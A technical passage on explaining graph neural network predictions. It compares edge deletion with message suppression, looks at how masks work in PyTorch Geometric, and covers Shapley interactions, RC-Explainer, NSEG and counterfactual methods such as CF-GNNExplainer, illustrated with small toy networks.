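A baseline can also replace messages. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, worried that a network trained on nodes with many edges might become unstable when most of them disappear, even if those edges were "superfluous for all purposes other than normalization". Their method, GraphMask, therefore learns a constant vector $b$ for each layer and substitutes it for every message it drops:

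$$\tilde m_{uv} = z_{uv}\,m_{uv} + (1 - z_{uv})\,b, \qquad z_{uv} \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The vector that replaces a dropped message is the same for all edges and graphs, so it carries no information about a particular neighbour. If the prediction stays the same, it didn't depend on the content of the dropped messages. It may still have depended on their edges, since deleting those edges would change the coefficients on the remaining ones.

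### When deletion and suppression agree

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that structural deletion and message suppression give exactly the same output if adding zero messages never changes the aggregate and the coefficient on an edge does not depend on which other edges exist. Any readout must also use only the final node states.

The proof is by induction on the layers. Both versions of the network start with the same node features. If their node states agree before a given layer, the surviving edges carry the same messages and, by the condition on coefficients, get the same weights. Suppression also leaves some zeros in the aggregate, but these have no effect. The states therefore agree after that layer too, and by induction the outputs agree.

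To see what happens when a condition fails, they took small untrained networks and tried every possible set of removed edges on an irregular graph:

| Layer | Do zero messages leave the aggregate unchanged? | Are coefficients independent of other edges? | Largest difference in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | yes | yes | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE with a sum | yes | yes | 0.000 |
| GCN | yes | no | 0.605 |
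| GATv2 | yes | no | 0.715 |
| GraphSAGE with an average | no | yes | 0.410 |

GraphSAGE is an architecture that allows different aggregates. Taking the maximum can also fail the condition that a zero message leaves the aggregate unchanged. The maximum of -2 and -1 is -1, but a third neighbour whose message is set to zero would raise it to 0.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. No common architecture does this, but a layer could multiply each message by the number of incoming edges before averaging. Such a layer would violate both conditions, but deletion and suppression would still agree because the multiplication cancels the division in the average.

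For layers that add up weighted messages, there is an exact formula for the difference in the first layer. Let $E$ be the set of edges and $U$ the ones to remove. The aggregate at $v$ after deletion minus the aggregate after suppression is

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{(u,v)\,\in\,E \setminus U} \big[c_{uv}(E \setminus U) - c_{uv}(E)\big]\, m_{uv},$$

where $m_{uv}$ is the message before weighting. The sum runs only over the edges that survive. A removed edge contributes nothing in either case, since deletion takes it away and suppression sets its message to zero. What differs is how much weight the remaining messages get.

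In the GCN example, deleting $c$'s edge lowers $v$'s degree count from 4 to 3 and raises the coefficients of $a$ and $b$ from 0.354 to 0.408. Deletion and suppression therefore differ by $2 \times 0.054 \approx 0.11$, even though $c$'s message was zero. In an attention layer, deleting an edge with weight $\alpha$ multiplies every surviving weight by $1/(1-\alpha)$. For $\alpha = 0.1$, the other weights grow by about 11%. For $\alpha = 0.9$, they grow tenfold, because the remaining neighbours share all of the target's attention after deletion but only a tenth of it after suppression. The choice of intervention therefore tends to matter most for the edges with the highest attention scores.

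A large shift in coefficients doesn't always produce a large gap. If two surviving messages are 1 and -1 and both coefficients rise by 2, the changes cancel. The formula no longer applies in later layers, because the node states, and therefore the messages, already differ.

### The choice hidden in the software

The software often determines which intervention users perform. In PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library for graph neural networks, an edge mask multiplies each message after the layer has computed it (*Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing*). In a GCN or GAT, this happens after normalization or attention. Setting a mask weight to zero is therefore message suppression. Self-loops that the layer adds keep a weight of 1, so an edge mask can't suppress a node's message to itself.

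The library also has a fidelity function, which measures how removing or keeping the explanation subgraph changes the output. The function calls a routine in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.explainer* that passes the complete list of edges to the network, multiplies node features by a node mask and multiplies messages by an edge mask. It therefore deletes no edges, although PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity* says that one version of the score removes the subgraph "from the entire graph", which a reader would probably take to mean structural deletion. Fractional masks don't completely suppress messages either, so an edge with a weight of 0.6 in the explanation still sends 40% of its message after removal.

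Suppression can also be a deliberate choice. *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) masks messages but computes degrees on the unmasked graph, and credits this with guaranteeing that a mask of all ones reproduces the original output exactly. The guarantee is correct, but it doesn't favour suppression, because degrees recomputed from a mask of all ones would also equal the original degrees. The two designs differ only when some weights are below 1.

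An instruction to "set the edge weight to zero" is ambiguous. In a GCN, doing this before the network computes degrees has the same effect as deleting the edge, while doing it afterwards only suppresses the message.

Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, compared "hard" removal, which takes edges out of the graph, with "soft" removal, which sets their weights to zero. They ranked explainers by how well the selected edges alone preserved the prediction, and the top three differed between the two kinds of removal on five of six datasets. On two of those five, the network was a GIN, for which deleting edges and blocking their messages should be equivalent. A likely reason for the difference is that their hard removal also reduces the number of nodes, so the readout loses some states. The zero weights may also have failed to block the messages completely. In a separate test with retraining,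 Amara and colleagues suspected that the network still used some of the information on softly removed edges.

### Rankings built one way and scored the other

An explainer that alters edges to find out which ones matter uses a particular intervention. If the evaluation uses a different one, the explainer may score poorly because the two measure different things. Di Mauro and colleagues tested this by building rankings with each of two interventions and scoring every ranking with both.

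They used nine graph-classification datasets, four synthetic and five real, and 22 combinations of dataset and architecture. For each combination, they trained networks from ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers, which makes 40 networks, and explained up to 50 test graphs per network. The explainer was integrated gradients, applied to a gate on each arc that opens gradually from 0 to 1. In one version the gate acts before normalization or attention, so closing it amounts to deletion. In the other it multiplies the finished message. The researchers then removed the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of the arcs and recorded how far the score $z$ for the originally predicted class fell. The result for one ranking is the area under this curve:

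$$F = \int_0^{0.5} \big[z(\text{intact graph}) - z(\text{top fraction } q \text{ removed})\big]\,dq.$$

In the nine GIN combinations, which served as a control, the class scores under the two interventions never differed by more than about 0.00001, which is rounding error. Excluding the networks for the Tox21 dataset, which were hardly better than guessing, left eight GCN and three GATv2 combinations for the main comparison.

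The table below compares rankings scored with the named intervention. Each number is the area for the ranking built with that intervention minus the area for the other ranking, so a positive number means the ranking built with that intervention did better.

| Dataset and network | Integrated gradients, deletion | Integrated gradients, suppression | GNNExplainer, deletion | GNNExplainer, suppression |
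|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | -0.548 | 0.285 | 1.380 | -0.319 |
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | -0.141 | -0.705 |
| SPMotif, GCN | 0.090 | 0.407 | 0.083 | -0.259 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | -0.112 | 1.243 | -0.021 | 0.063 |
| MUTAG, GCN | 0.438 | 0.300 | 0.046 | 0.039 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 0.380 | 0.031 |
| BACE, GCN | 0.484 | 0.353 | 0.230 | -0.021 |
| Reddit-Binary, GCN | 0.572 | 0.681 | 0.093 | -0.045 |
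| MUTAG, GATv2 | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.037 | 0.000 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.105 | 0.030 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.189 | 0.036 |

With integrated gradients, each ranking beat the other in 9 of the 11 cases when scored by the same kind of removal used to build it. Some of the differences are large. Dividing an area by 0.5 gives the average difference over the range of removals. On BA-MultiShapes, when both rankings were scored by deletion, the one built by deletion lowered the class score by an average of about 3 points more than the other.

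A home advantage is not very surprising for this method, because the scores in each version add up to the change in output when its own intervention removes every edge. But on Synth-Dist, where the network must tell whether two house motifs are close together or far apart, the ranking built by suppression did better under both interventions. The same was true on average for BA-2Motifs, though the result varied with the network's depth. The sum of the two home advantages was 0.43 with two layers and -0.92 with four.

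For GNNExplainer, each mask did better than the other under the intervention used to build it in only 4 of the 11 cases. In 4 others, the mask built by deletion did better under both interventions, and on BA-MultiShapes each mask did better under the intervention used to build the other. These results are less reliable, because restarting GNNExplainer on the same graph often gave a quite different ranking. In a pilot, increasing the optimization from the usual 100 steps to as many as 1,600 did not make the rankings stable. The mask for the toy network with a sum also depends on its starting point.

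A simpler comparison doesn't require stable rankings. Di Mauro and colleagues took each ranking from PyTorch Geometric's version of GNNExplainer and scored it under both suppression and deletion. The areas differed clearly in 7 of the 11 cases, with suppression giving the larger area in 5 and deletion in 2.

Di Mauro and colleagues also compared GNNExplainer with SubgraphX, deleting the same number of arcs for both. GNNExplainer's selection flipped the prediction clearly more often in seven of the nine cases they completed. But the original SubgraphX chooses its subgraph by zeroing node features, so a test that deletes arcs may have put it at a disadvantage, and they rightly decline to rank the two methods on this evidence.

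A benchmark that scores many explainers with one removal routine has the same weakness. If that routine suppresses messages, as PyTorch Geometric's does, an explainer that deletes edges, such as Gem, could score lower than one that masks messages only because the benchmark uses a different kind of removal.

### Which output and which edges

The answer also depends on which output is measured. Suppose a removal changes a network's scores for two classes from 4 and 1 to 2 and -1. The predicted class's score has fallen by 2, but its lead over the other class is still 3, so its probability is unchanged. Di Mauro and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the probability and with the margin, which for two classes is this lead. Both integrated-gradients rankings had a home advantage in nine cases on the class score, eight on the margin and nine on the probability. The nine cases on the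 probability differed from those on the class score because SPMotif lost its home advantage and BA-2Motifs gained one.

The sign of an effect can depend on whether it is measured on the class score or the probability. For the fixed GNNExplainer rankings on BA-2Motifs, suppression gave a larger area than deletion on the class score (by 0.363) but a smaller one on the probability (by 0.0285). Reporting only one of these could lead to the opposite conclusion from reporting only the other.

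The main experiment ranks and removes single arcs, so it can cut the message from $u$ to $v$ and leave the one from $v$ to $u$. When the researchers added up the two scores of each edge and removed both directions together, the rankings won at home in all 11 cases, including BA-2Motifs and Synth-Dist. The whole edge is also a more natural unit for molecules, because a chemical bond has no direction. Tied scores mattered much less, and breaking the ties in 20 random ways changed none of the verdicts.

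The evidence all comes from graph classification and includes only three GATv2 cases, all molecular, so it gives little indication of how often the choice matters for node classification or in networks with attention. A larger area shows that the output is sensitive to a particular intervention on the top-ranked edges, and Di Mauro and colleagues don't claim that it means a better explanation.

### Matching the intervention to the question

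The right intervention depends on the question. Suppose a GCN has classified paper $v$ as "genetics", and someone asks whether it would have done so if $v$ had not cited $u$. Without the citation, both papers would have had a lower degree, and the network would have weighted their other neighbours differently. Structural deletion includes these changes, so it fits this question. Since Cora's edges carry messages both ways, the deletion should remove both arcs.

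Suppression is the better way to test whether the network used what $u$ sent to $v$, because deleting the edge can also change the other coefficients. In the averaging example, deletion has a large effect only because the other two neighbours gain weight, so it would be misleading to say that the network relied on information from $c$. To test the role of a single word in $u$, the natural intervention is to switch off that word and leave everything else unchanged. To test what the network would predict if $u$ had never existed, the intervention has to remove all of its edges and any contribution it makes to a readout.

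Structural deletion may not be enough to show what a network would have predicted if a relation had never existed. Reddit-Binary has no node features, so Di Mauro and colleagues used each node's degree as its feature. Their proof assumes that removing edges leaves the features unchanged, and the close agreement between deletion and suppression for GIN implies that the experiment did the same. A node that loses one of its ten edges therefore still has 10 as its feature. That is reasonable for comparing two interventions on the network's edges. But modelling the case where two users never interacted would also require updating their degree features, and deletion and suppression could then differ even in a GIN.

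Either intervention can put the network in a state that did not occur in training. Deletion can create a chemically impossible molecule, and suppression can leave a node with a degree of ten but only nine messages.

When the question doesn't determine which intervention to use, Di Mauro and colleagues recommend running both and reporting the output, the target and the unit of removal along with the result. Comparing the two is also useful because the difference between their effects is due to the readjustment of the surviving messages. In the averaging network, silencing $a$ lowers the output by 1/3, but deleting it lowers the output by only 1/6, because the extra weight on $b$ and $c$ makes up for half of the lost message. Deleting $c$ affects the output only through this readjustment.

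## Neighbours that duplicate one another or act together

Removing neighbours one at a time can miss the influence of redundant neighbours, whatever the kind of removal. In the toy network $y = \min(a+b+c,\,1)$ with $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$, removing $a$ or $b$ alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0.

A small change to the network produces the opposite error. Take

$$y = \max(a+b+c-1,\ 0),$$

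which a single ReLU can compute. The same inputs again give 1, but now the output needs both $a$ and $b$. Removing either one costs the whole output, so the single removal effects are 1, 1 and 0. They add up to 2, twice what the network has to lose. Below, the first version is the capped network and the second the threshold network.

| Neighbours present (with or without $c$) | Capped network | Threshold network |
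|---|---|---|
| Neither $a$ nor $b$ | 0 | 0 |
| Only one of $a$ and $b$ | 1 | 0 |
| Both $a$ and $b$ | 1 | 1 |

Three scores cannot completely describe either network if the effect of removing any set of neighbours must equal the sum of their scores. In the capped network, $a$ and $b$ would each need a score of 0, but removing both has an effect of 1. In the threshold network, each would need a score of 1, but removing both still has an effect of only 1. A ranking contains even less information. If it ties $a$ and $b$ and puts $c$ last, it is the same for both networks, although the capped network needs only one of $a$ and $b$ and the threshold network needs both.

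Whether two neighbours are redundant also depends on the intervention. If a network averages their values and both are 1, structural deletion of either neighbour leaves the output unchanged, but suppressing either one's message halves it.

### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers call the capped network's problem overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses it for neural networks generally, not graph networks specifically, with a standard example: Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so by the simple counterfactual test, neither rock caused it to shatter.

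In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have. Some language models contain similar backup components, which have a visible effect only after someone disables the component that normally performs the task. Deleting an edge in a graph attention network can have a similar result, because the softmax redistributes the deleted neighbour's weight among the remaining neighbours.

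It is unclear how often true redundancy occurs. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large language models, where several causes of one effect usually add up, so that each has a measurable effect of its own. But whether effects add up can depend on the output measured. Suppose each of two neighbours adds 3 to the predicted class's lead over the only other class, and the lead is 0 without them. Removing one lowers the lead by 3, and removing both lowers it by 6. The probability of the class is 0.998 with both neighbours, 0.953 with one and 0.5 with neither. Removing one reduces the probability by only 0.045, while removing both reduces it by about eleven times as much, so the two neighbours look largely redundant when the output measured is the probability.

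Mueller recommends searching over sets of components, and activating inactive components as well as disabling active ones. The toy networks show why activation helps. Adding $a$ to an otherwise empty neighbourhood raises the capped network's output from 0 to 1 but does nothing in the threshold network. So adding neighbours one at a time reveals redundancy, while removing them one at a time reveals joint dependence. More complicated arrangements require tests on sets of neighbours, and $n$ neighbours form $2^n$ sets.

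### Averaging over coalitions

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, use all of these sets. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ neighbours and $\nu(T)$ the output when only the neighbours in $T$ are present. In this context, $T$ is a coalition and the neighbours are players. The Shapley value of neighbour $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[\nu(T \cup \{i\}) - \nu(T)\big].$$

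The weights make the Shapley value an average over all orders of arrival. In the capped network, $a$ adds 1 only if it arrives before $b$. In the threshold network, it adds 1 only if it arrives after $b$. Since $a$ arrives before $b$ in half of the orders, the Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0 in both networks.

Shapley values improve on single removals, which gave $a$ and $b$ nothing in one network and too much in the other. But they give the same scores in both networks, and no other formula of this type could distinguish the two. Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four axioms, and three of those axioms are enough to determine the scores here: a neighbour that never changes the output gets 0, interchangeable neighbours get equal scores, and all the scores add up to the total effect.

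The sum that defines a Shapley value has a term for every coalition, so methods for graphs mostly differ in how they avoid computing it in full. A common shortcut, described in *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference* (2025), is to run the network on a much smaller sample of coalitions and fit the outputs with a linear model whose coefficients approximate the Shapley values.

*GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) applies this shortcut to nodes and features together. For a prediction about node $v$, the players are $v$'s own features and the other nodes within reach. An absent feature takes its average value over the dataset, and an absent node loses all its edges. This can cut off a distant node that is still in the coalition, so GraphSVX restores one shortest path from that node to $v$ and gives the nodes along it average features.

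With $B$ features and $D$ nodes, there are $2^{B+D}$ coalitions. GraphSVX reduces this to $2^B + 2^D$ by varying the features with no other nodes present, then varying the nodes with all the features present, and it samples from these. Duval and Malliaros report that this didn't change the explanations, but in general it can. Suppose the output is the product of one of $v$'s features and one neighbour's number, both 1, with 0 standing for absence. Ordinary Shapley values give each of them 1/2. The separate scheme gives the feature 0, because it has no effect when the neighbour is absent, and gives the neighbour 1.

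SubgraphX, the method of Yuan and colleagues, treats a candidate subgraph as a single player and each node outside it as a separate player. In both toy networks, the pair of $a$ and $b$ has a Shapley value of 1, while $a$ alone has 1/2. The method starts from the whole graph, prunes nodes one by one, and searches more often along branches that have scored well. It estimates each Shapley value from 100 random coalitions. For molecules with about 25 atoms, an explanation took 78 seconds on average, compared with 16 for GNNExplainer. A version that evaluated every coalition took more than 10 hours.

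Much of the speedup comes from a limit on distance. In a network with $L$ layers, SubgraphX forms coalitions only from nodes within $L$ steps of the candidate subgraph and always sets the features of more distant nodes to zero. Without this limit, an explanation took 865 seconds. But nodes up to $2L$ steps apart can still interact, because a node halfway between them receives information from both. A nonlinear readout can make even more distant nodes interact. Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups far apart, and either one is enough for the network to predict "mutagenic". When SubgraphX scores one group, the other's features are already set to zero, so the group gets full credit even though the network would still predict "mutagenic" without it.

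### Scores for pairs and larger groups

To tell the toy networks apart, we need a score for the pair in addition to the scores for its members. The interaction of $a$ and $b$, given that the neighbours in $T$ are present, is the gain from adding both minus the gains from adding each one alone:

$$\Delta_{ab}(T) = \nu(T \cup \{a,b\}) - \nu(T \cup \{a\}) - \nu(T \cup \{b\}) + \nu(T).$$

The interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$ in the capped network and $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ in the threshold network, whether or not $c$ is present. A negative interaction means that the neighbours are at least partly redundant, and a positive one means that their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

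Another way to see this is to write the output as a polynomial. Let $z_a$ be 1 if $a$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and likewise for $b$. The capped network computes $z_a + z_b - z_a z_b$, and the threshold network computes $z_a z_b$. The coefficients are called Möbius interactions, and for any set $S$ of neighbours the coefficient is

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,\nu(T).$$

A Shapley value divides each coefficient equally among the neighbours in its term. In the capped network, $a$ gets $1 - 1/2$, and in the threshold network it gets $0 + 1/2$. The coefficients fully describe how the output depends on which neighbours are present, but there are $2^n$ of them. Heidari and Rabusseau therefore train a compact model of the polynomial whose structure follows the graph.

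Exact computation is sometimes possible because message passing sets many coefficients to zero. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* introduces GraphSHAP-IQ, which works for predictions about whole graphs. If the readout is linear, the output is a weighted sum of the nodes' final states, so a group of nodes can have a nonzero coefficient only if all of them lie in the receptive field of some one node. The number of network runs is then at most

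$$n \cdot 2^{r},$$

where $r$ is the size of the largest receptive field. For one molecule with 30 atoms, GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693 runs instead of about a billion. The advantage shrinks as layers widen the receptive fields. On the Mutagenicity data, the speed-up was around 100,000-fold for one layer and 100-fold for three.

In that 30-atom molecule, which the network correctly classified as mutagenic, the interactions within the nitro groups contributed more than the nitrogen atoms did individually. In a molecule with a benzene ring, the largest positive coefficient was for all six ring carbons together. A ranking of atoms could have put these six at the top, but it could not have shown that the network responded to the complete ring.

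The restriction to a linear readout matters, because when the researchers gave a two-layer GCN a nonlinear readout, groups of atoms too far apart to share a receptive field also had nonzero coefficients. They warn that many Shapley methods for graphs, including SubgraphX, implicitly treat such interactions as negligible.

Even exact values depend on how the method represents an absent node. GraphSHAP-IQ replaces the node's features with the graph's average, which is 2/3 in the toy networks. As with PGM-Explainer's replacements, the capped network then always outputs 1, so all Shapley values and interactions are 0. In the threshold network, the sum never falls below 4/3, which is above the threshold of 1. The network therefore behaves like a linear function, with Shapley values of 1/3, 1/3 and $-2/3$ and no interactions. The scores no longer show the redundancy in the capped network or the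 joint dependence in the threshold network.

### Adding edges one at a time

RC-Explainer, the method of Wang and colleagues, follows one order of arrival instead of averaging over all of them. It starts with no edges and keeps adding the edge that helps most, given those it has already chosen. If $G$ is the full graph, $\hat y$ the class the network predicts for it, and $G_{k-1}$ the edges chosen so far, the effect of adding edge $e$ is

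$$A(e \mid G_{k-1}) = p(\hat y \mid G)\,\ln \frac{p(\hat y \mid G_{k-1} \cup \{e\})}{p(\hat y \mid G_{k-1})}.$$

The probabilities come from running the trained network on the chosen edges alone. The reward for choosing $e$ is this effect, plus 1 if the network now predicts $\hat y$ or minus 1 if it doesn't.

Testing every remaining edge at each step would take 87 tests to choose 3 edges out of 30. The paper's Reddit graphs have 595 edges on average, and choosing a tenth of those edges would take almost 34,000 tests. RC-Explainer therefore trains a second network to choose edges, rewarding it for its choices on many training graphs. On a new graph, this network predicts which edge to add next without measuring each edge's effect.

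With only the top tenth of the edges, RC-Explainer preserved more predictions than the other methods on Reddit graphs and scene graphs as well as on molecules. It preserved 47.2% of predictions on the Reddit graphs, compared with 30.0% for the next best method, and 97.6% on scene graphs, compared with 89.4% for the gradient method Grad-CAM. The lead is smaller for larger explanations. Averaged over sizes from 10% to 100% of the edges, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead on scene graphs, at 0.917 compared with 0.901. RC-Explainer took 0.7 seconds per molecule but 24 seconds per Reddit graph, where GNNExplainer took 2 seconds.

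Wang and colleagues credit the results partly to "coalition effects" between edges, meaning that some edges have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. The comparison with other explainers doesn't isolate this, since the methods differ in many ways. Their example of two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, in which the second bond raises the probability from 0.72 to 0.95, doesn't isolate it either. If the second bond alone also gave 0.72 and a graph without edges gave 0.49, the combined effect would just be the sum of the two separate effects.

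Adding edges sometimes made the explanations worse. On scene graphs, the share of preserved predictions dropped steeply when the explanation grew from 10% to 20% of the edges. In one picture of surfing, RC-Explainer first selected the surfboard on the water, which nearly recovered the prediction, and then a footprint on the sand. Wang and colleagues suspect that disconnected fragments like these are too different from the training graphs, but they did not test this separately.

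### The probability of being necessary and sufficient

A third approach gives a single score to a whole explanation. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, look for the subgraph that is most likely to be both necessary and sufficient. Let $Y_\xi$ be the prediction when the explanation $\xi$ is the input, and $Y_{\xi^c}$ the prediction when the input is something else. The probability of necessity and sufficiency is

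$$\text{PNS}(\xi) = P\big(Y_\xi = \hat y \ \text{ and } \ Y_{\xi^c} \neq \hat y\big).$$

The difficulty lies in the word "and". The network's output for the explanation gives the probability of the first event, and its outputs for other inputs give the probability of the second. Neither output contains information about how often the two events would occur together. For any two events, though, $P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ or } B)$, and the last term is at most 1. Therefore

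$$\text{PNS}(\xi) \ \geq\ \max\big\{0,\ P(Y_\xi = \hat y) + P(Y_{\xi^c} \neq \hat y) - 1\big\}.$$

NSEG, the method in the paper, maximizes this lower bound. In one example, the explanation gives a probability of 0.93 for "mutagenic", and three altered versions give 0.44, 0.41 and 0.38, which average 0.41. If these three represent the alternatives, the average probability of "not mutagenic" after alteration is $1 - 0.41 = 0.59$, and the bound is $0.93 + 0.59 - 1 = 0.52$. The exact value can't exceed the smaller of the two probabilities, 0.59, so it lies between 0.52 and 0.59.

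The bound is exact under monotonicity, which rules out cases where the alternative input would produce $\hat y$ but the explanation would not. Cai and colleagues point out that monotonicity may not hold for the candidates NSEG considers during its search. This is because they treat the network's class probabilities as the chances of a random prediction. If the prediction is always the most probable class, $Y_\xi$ is not random, the bound is exact, and the PNS is the share of alternatives that change the prediction, provided the explanation preserves it.

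A more serious problem is what counts as an alternative. In the formal definition for edges, it is any set of edges other than the explanation, including sets that contain the whole explanation. Cai and colleagues suggest giving all of them equal weight when there is no reason to favour some. Let $p$ be the probability of $\hat y$ for the explanation, $\bar p$ its average over all possible edge sets, and $M$ the number of such sets. Then the bound becomes

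$$\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{M}{M-1}\,(p - \bar p)\Big\}.$$

Since $\bar p$ is the same for every candidate, a higher bound just means a higher $p$. The score would then measure only sufficiency.

The algorithm escapes this because it samples differently. Like GNNExplainer, it learns a weight $m_e$ for each edge, and it creates alternatives by giving each edge the weight $1 - m_e$ plus random noise. The alternatives therefore cluster around the complement, and for explanations made of edges NSEG in effect maximizes

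$$p(\hat y \mid \text{explanation}) - \text{average } p(\hat y \mid \text{noisy complement}),$$

with size and entropy penalties.

For one mutagenic compound, a variant of NSEG that optimized only necessity selected the benzene ring, and one that optimized only sufficiency selected nearly the whole molecule. The full method selected the ring and an amino group. Cai and colleagues scored each method by the harmonic mean of the share of predictions that change when the explanation is removed and the share that stay the same when only the explanation is kept. On Mutagenicity, NSEG scored 98.6 and its closest rival 97.9. On graphs with planted cycles, NSEG scored 100 with fractional weights but only 39.3 after the researchers converted the weights into a definite set of edges. Two rivals did better, with 46.0 and 43.0. A high score with fractional weights therefore doesn't guarantee that the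 edges a user sees are necessary or sufficient.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, use the same kind of probability for a case that coalitions cannot resolve. A model takes three inputs and outputs 1 if $x_1 - x_2 > 1$ and 0 otherwise. All three inputs are 1, and an absent input becomes 0. The output is 0 for every coalition, so $x_1$ gets the same score as $x_3$, which the model ignores. Chen and colleagues therefore also test other samples with a similar value of $x_1$. If $x_2$ were $-0.5$, for example, setting $x_1$ to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. This shows that the model uses $x_1$, but the result depends partly on those other samples and not only on the prediction being explained.

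### The three methods on the two toy networks

RC-Explainer takes logarithms, so it needs probabilities above zero. We therefore treat an output of 0 in the toy networks as a probability of 0.1 and an output of 1 as a probability of 0.9. For NSEG, we leave out the noise and use the complement as the only alternative. We compute Shapley values and interactions on the original scale.

| Quantity | Capped network | Threshold network |
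|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of $a$, $b$, $c$ | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Interaction of $a$ and $b$ | -1 | 1 |
| RC-Explainer's reward for choosing $a$, $b$ or $c$ first | 2.98, 2.98, -1 | -1, -1, -1 |
| Its reward for adding $b$ or $c$ after $a$ | 1, 1 | 2.98, -1 |
| NSEG's bound for $a$ alone | 0 | 0 |
| NSEG's bound for $a$ and $b$ together | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the capped network, RC-Explainer gives all the credit to whichever of $a$ and $b$ it chooses first, which makes the other indistinguishable from the irrelevant $c$. Something similar may happen in practice, since Wang and colleagues observed that their method picks edges at random once it has chosen the most influential ones. Some of those later edges could be duplicates of the ones chosen earlier.

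In the threshold network, no neighbour helps by itself, so all three get the same reward at the first step. A good first choice makes a later choice valuable, but the paper's training formula weights each choice only by its immediate reward. Training therefore does not favour the second network starting with $a$ rather than $c$. If it starts with $c$, an explanation limited to two edges will not preserve the prediction.

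NSEG selects $a$ and $b$ in both networks, because neither neighbour is both necessary and sufficient alone. This pair is correct, and a better explanation than the single neighbour that GNNExplainer keeps in the capped network. But the bound is 0.8 for both networks, so, like the Shapley values, it does not show whether the prediction requires one of the neighbours or both.

Three extra runs can show whether a pair of neighbours duplicate each other or act together. One run leaves out $a$, one leaves out $b$ and one leaves out both. Testing every subset of ten neighbours would take 1,024 runs. It takes fewer runs to search for the smallest set of neighbours whose removal changes the prediction. That set contains both neighbours in the capped network but only one in the threshold network.

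## The smallest change that flips a prediction

A counterfactual explanation is a smallest edit to the graph that changes the predicted class. For a graph $G$ and a network $f$, it is the edited graph $G'$ that solves

$$\min_{G'}\ d(G, G') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G') \neq f(G),$$

where $d$ usually counts the edges that differ. If the edit may only delete edges, the solution is the smallest set of edges whose removal changes the prediction.

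The toy networks show how this differs from the earlier quantities. The neighbours $a$, $b$ and $c$ again carry 1, 1 and 0, and we now count an output of at least 1/2 as a "positive" prediction.

| | Capped network | Threshold network |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing $a$ alone | 0 | 1 |
| Smallest set that preserves "positive" | $a$, or $b$ | $a$ and $b$ |
| Smallest removal that flips it | $a$ and $b$ | $a$, or $b$ |

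A sufficient subgraph preserves the prediction, while a counterfactual explanation changes it, and the answers for the two networks here are swapped. A removal effect measures how much a deletion changes the output, and a large effect need not flip the prediction. With two classes, a deletion that lowers the probability of the predicted class from 0.99 to 0.55 does not change the prediction, but one that lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49 does.

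### Deleting edges until the class changes

The early method that most later ones build on comes from Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*. It gives every edge within the target's reach an adjustable number, and a sigmoid with a cut-off at 0.5 turns each number into a decision to keep or delete the edge. The method recomputes degrees after each change, so this is structural deletion, but self-loops always stay. If $\hat y$ is the original class, the search minimizes

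$$\mathbb{1}[\text{class unchanged}]\cdot \log P(\hat y \mid \text{edited graph}) \;+\; \beta \cdot (\text{number of deleted edges}).$$

While the predicted class is unchanged, the first term lowers the probability of $\hat y$. Once the class flips, this term disappears and the second term restores removed edges to the graph. The search runs for 500 rounds and returns the smallest change found that flips the class.

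Lucic and colleagues tested the method on three synthetic datasets with planted motifs, using a three-layer GCN for each. It flipped the prediction for 79% of nodes on Tree-Cycles, 93% on Tree-Grid and 61% on BA-Shapes, deleting between 1.5 and 2.4 edges on average. Removing the edges that GNNExplainer selects flipped only 45%, 65% and 18% of predictions, respectively, when the explanation was as large as the motif. This is unsurprising because GNNExplainer is designed to find edges that preserve a prediction.

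A baseline that repeatedly deletes random edges eventually flipped every node in all three datasets, though on BA-Shapes it had to delete an average of 503 edges. Flips therefore existed for the nodes that CF-GNNExplainer missed. Another baseline deletes all the edges around the target. On Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, this flipped none of the nodes in motifs, even though deleting just two edges can flip such a node. These GCNs evidently still predict "in a motif" for a node with no neighbours.

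### Preserving and flipping at once

A set of edges whose removal flips the prediction may be only part of what the network used. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a mutagenic molecule in which deleting three edges breaks up the nitrobenzene structure (a benzene ring with a nitro group) and flips the prediction. Those three edges alone don't show what the structure was.

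Their method, CF², therefore learns a mask that has to pass two tests. Let $s$ be the strongest class other than $\hat y$. The masked graph should favour $\hat y$ over $s$, and the complement should favour $s$ over $\hat y$, each by a margin of 0.5:

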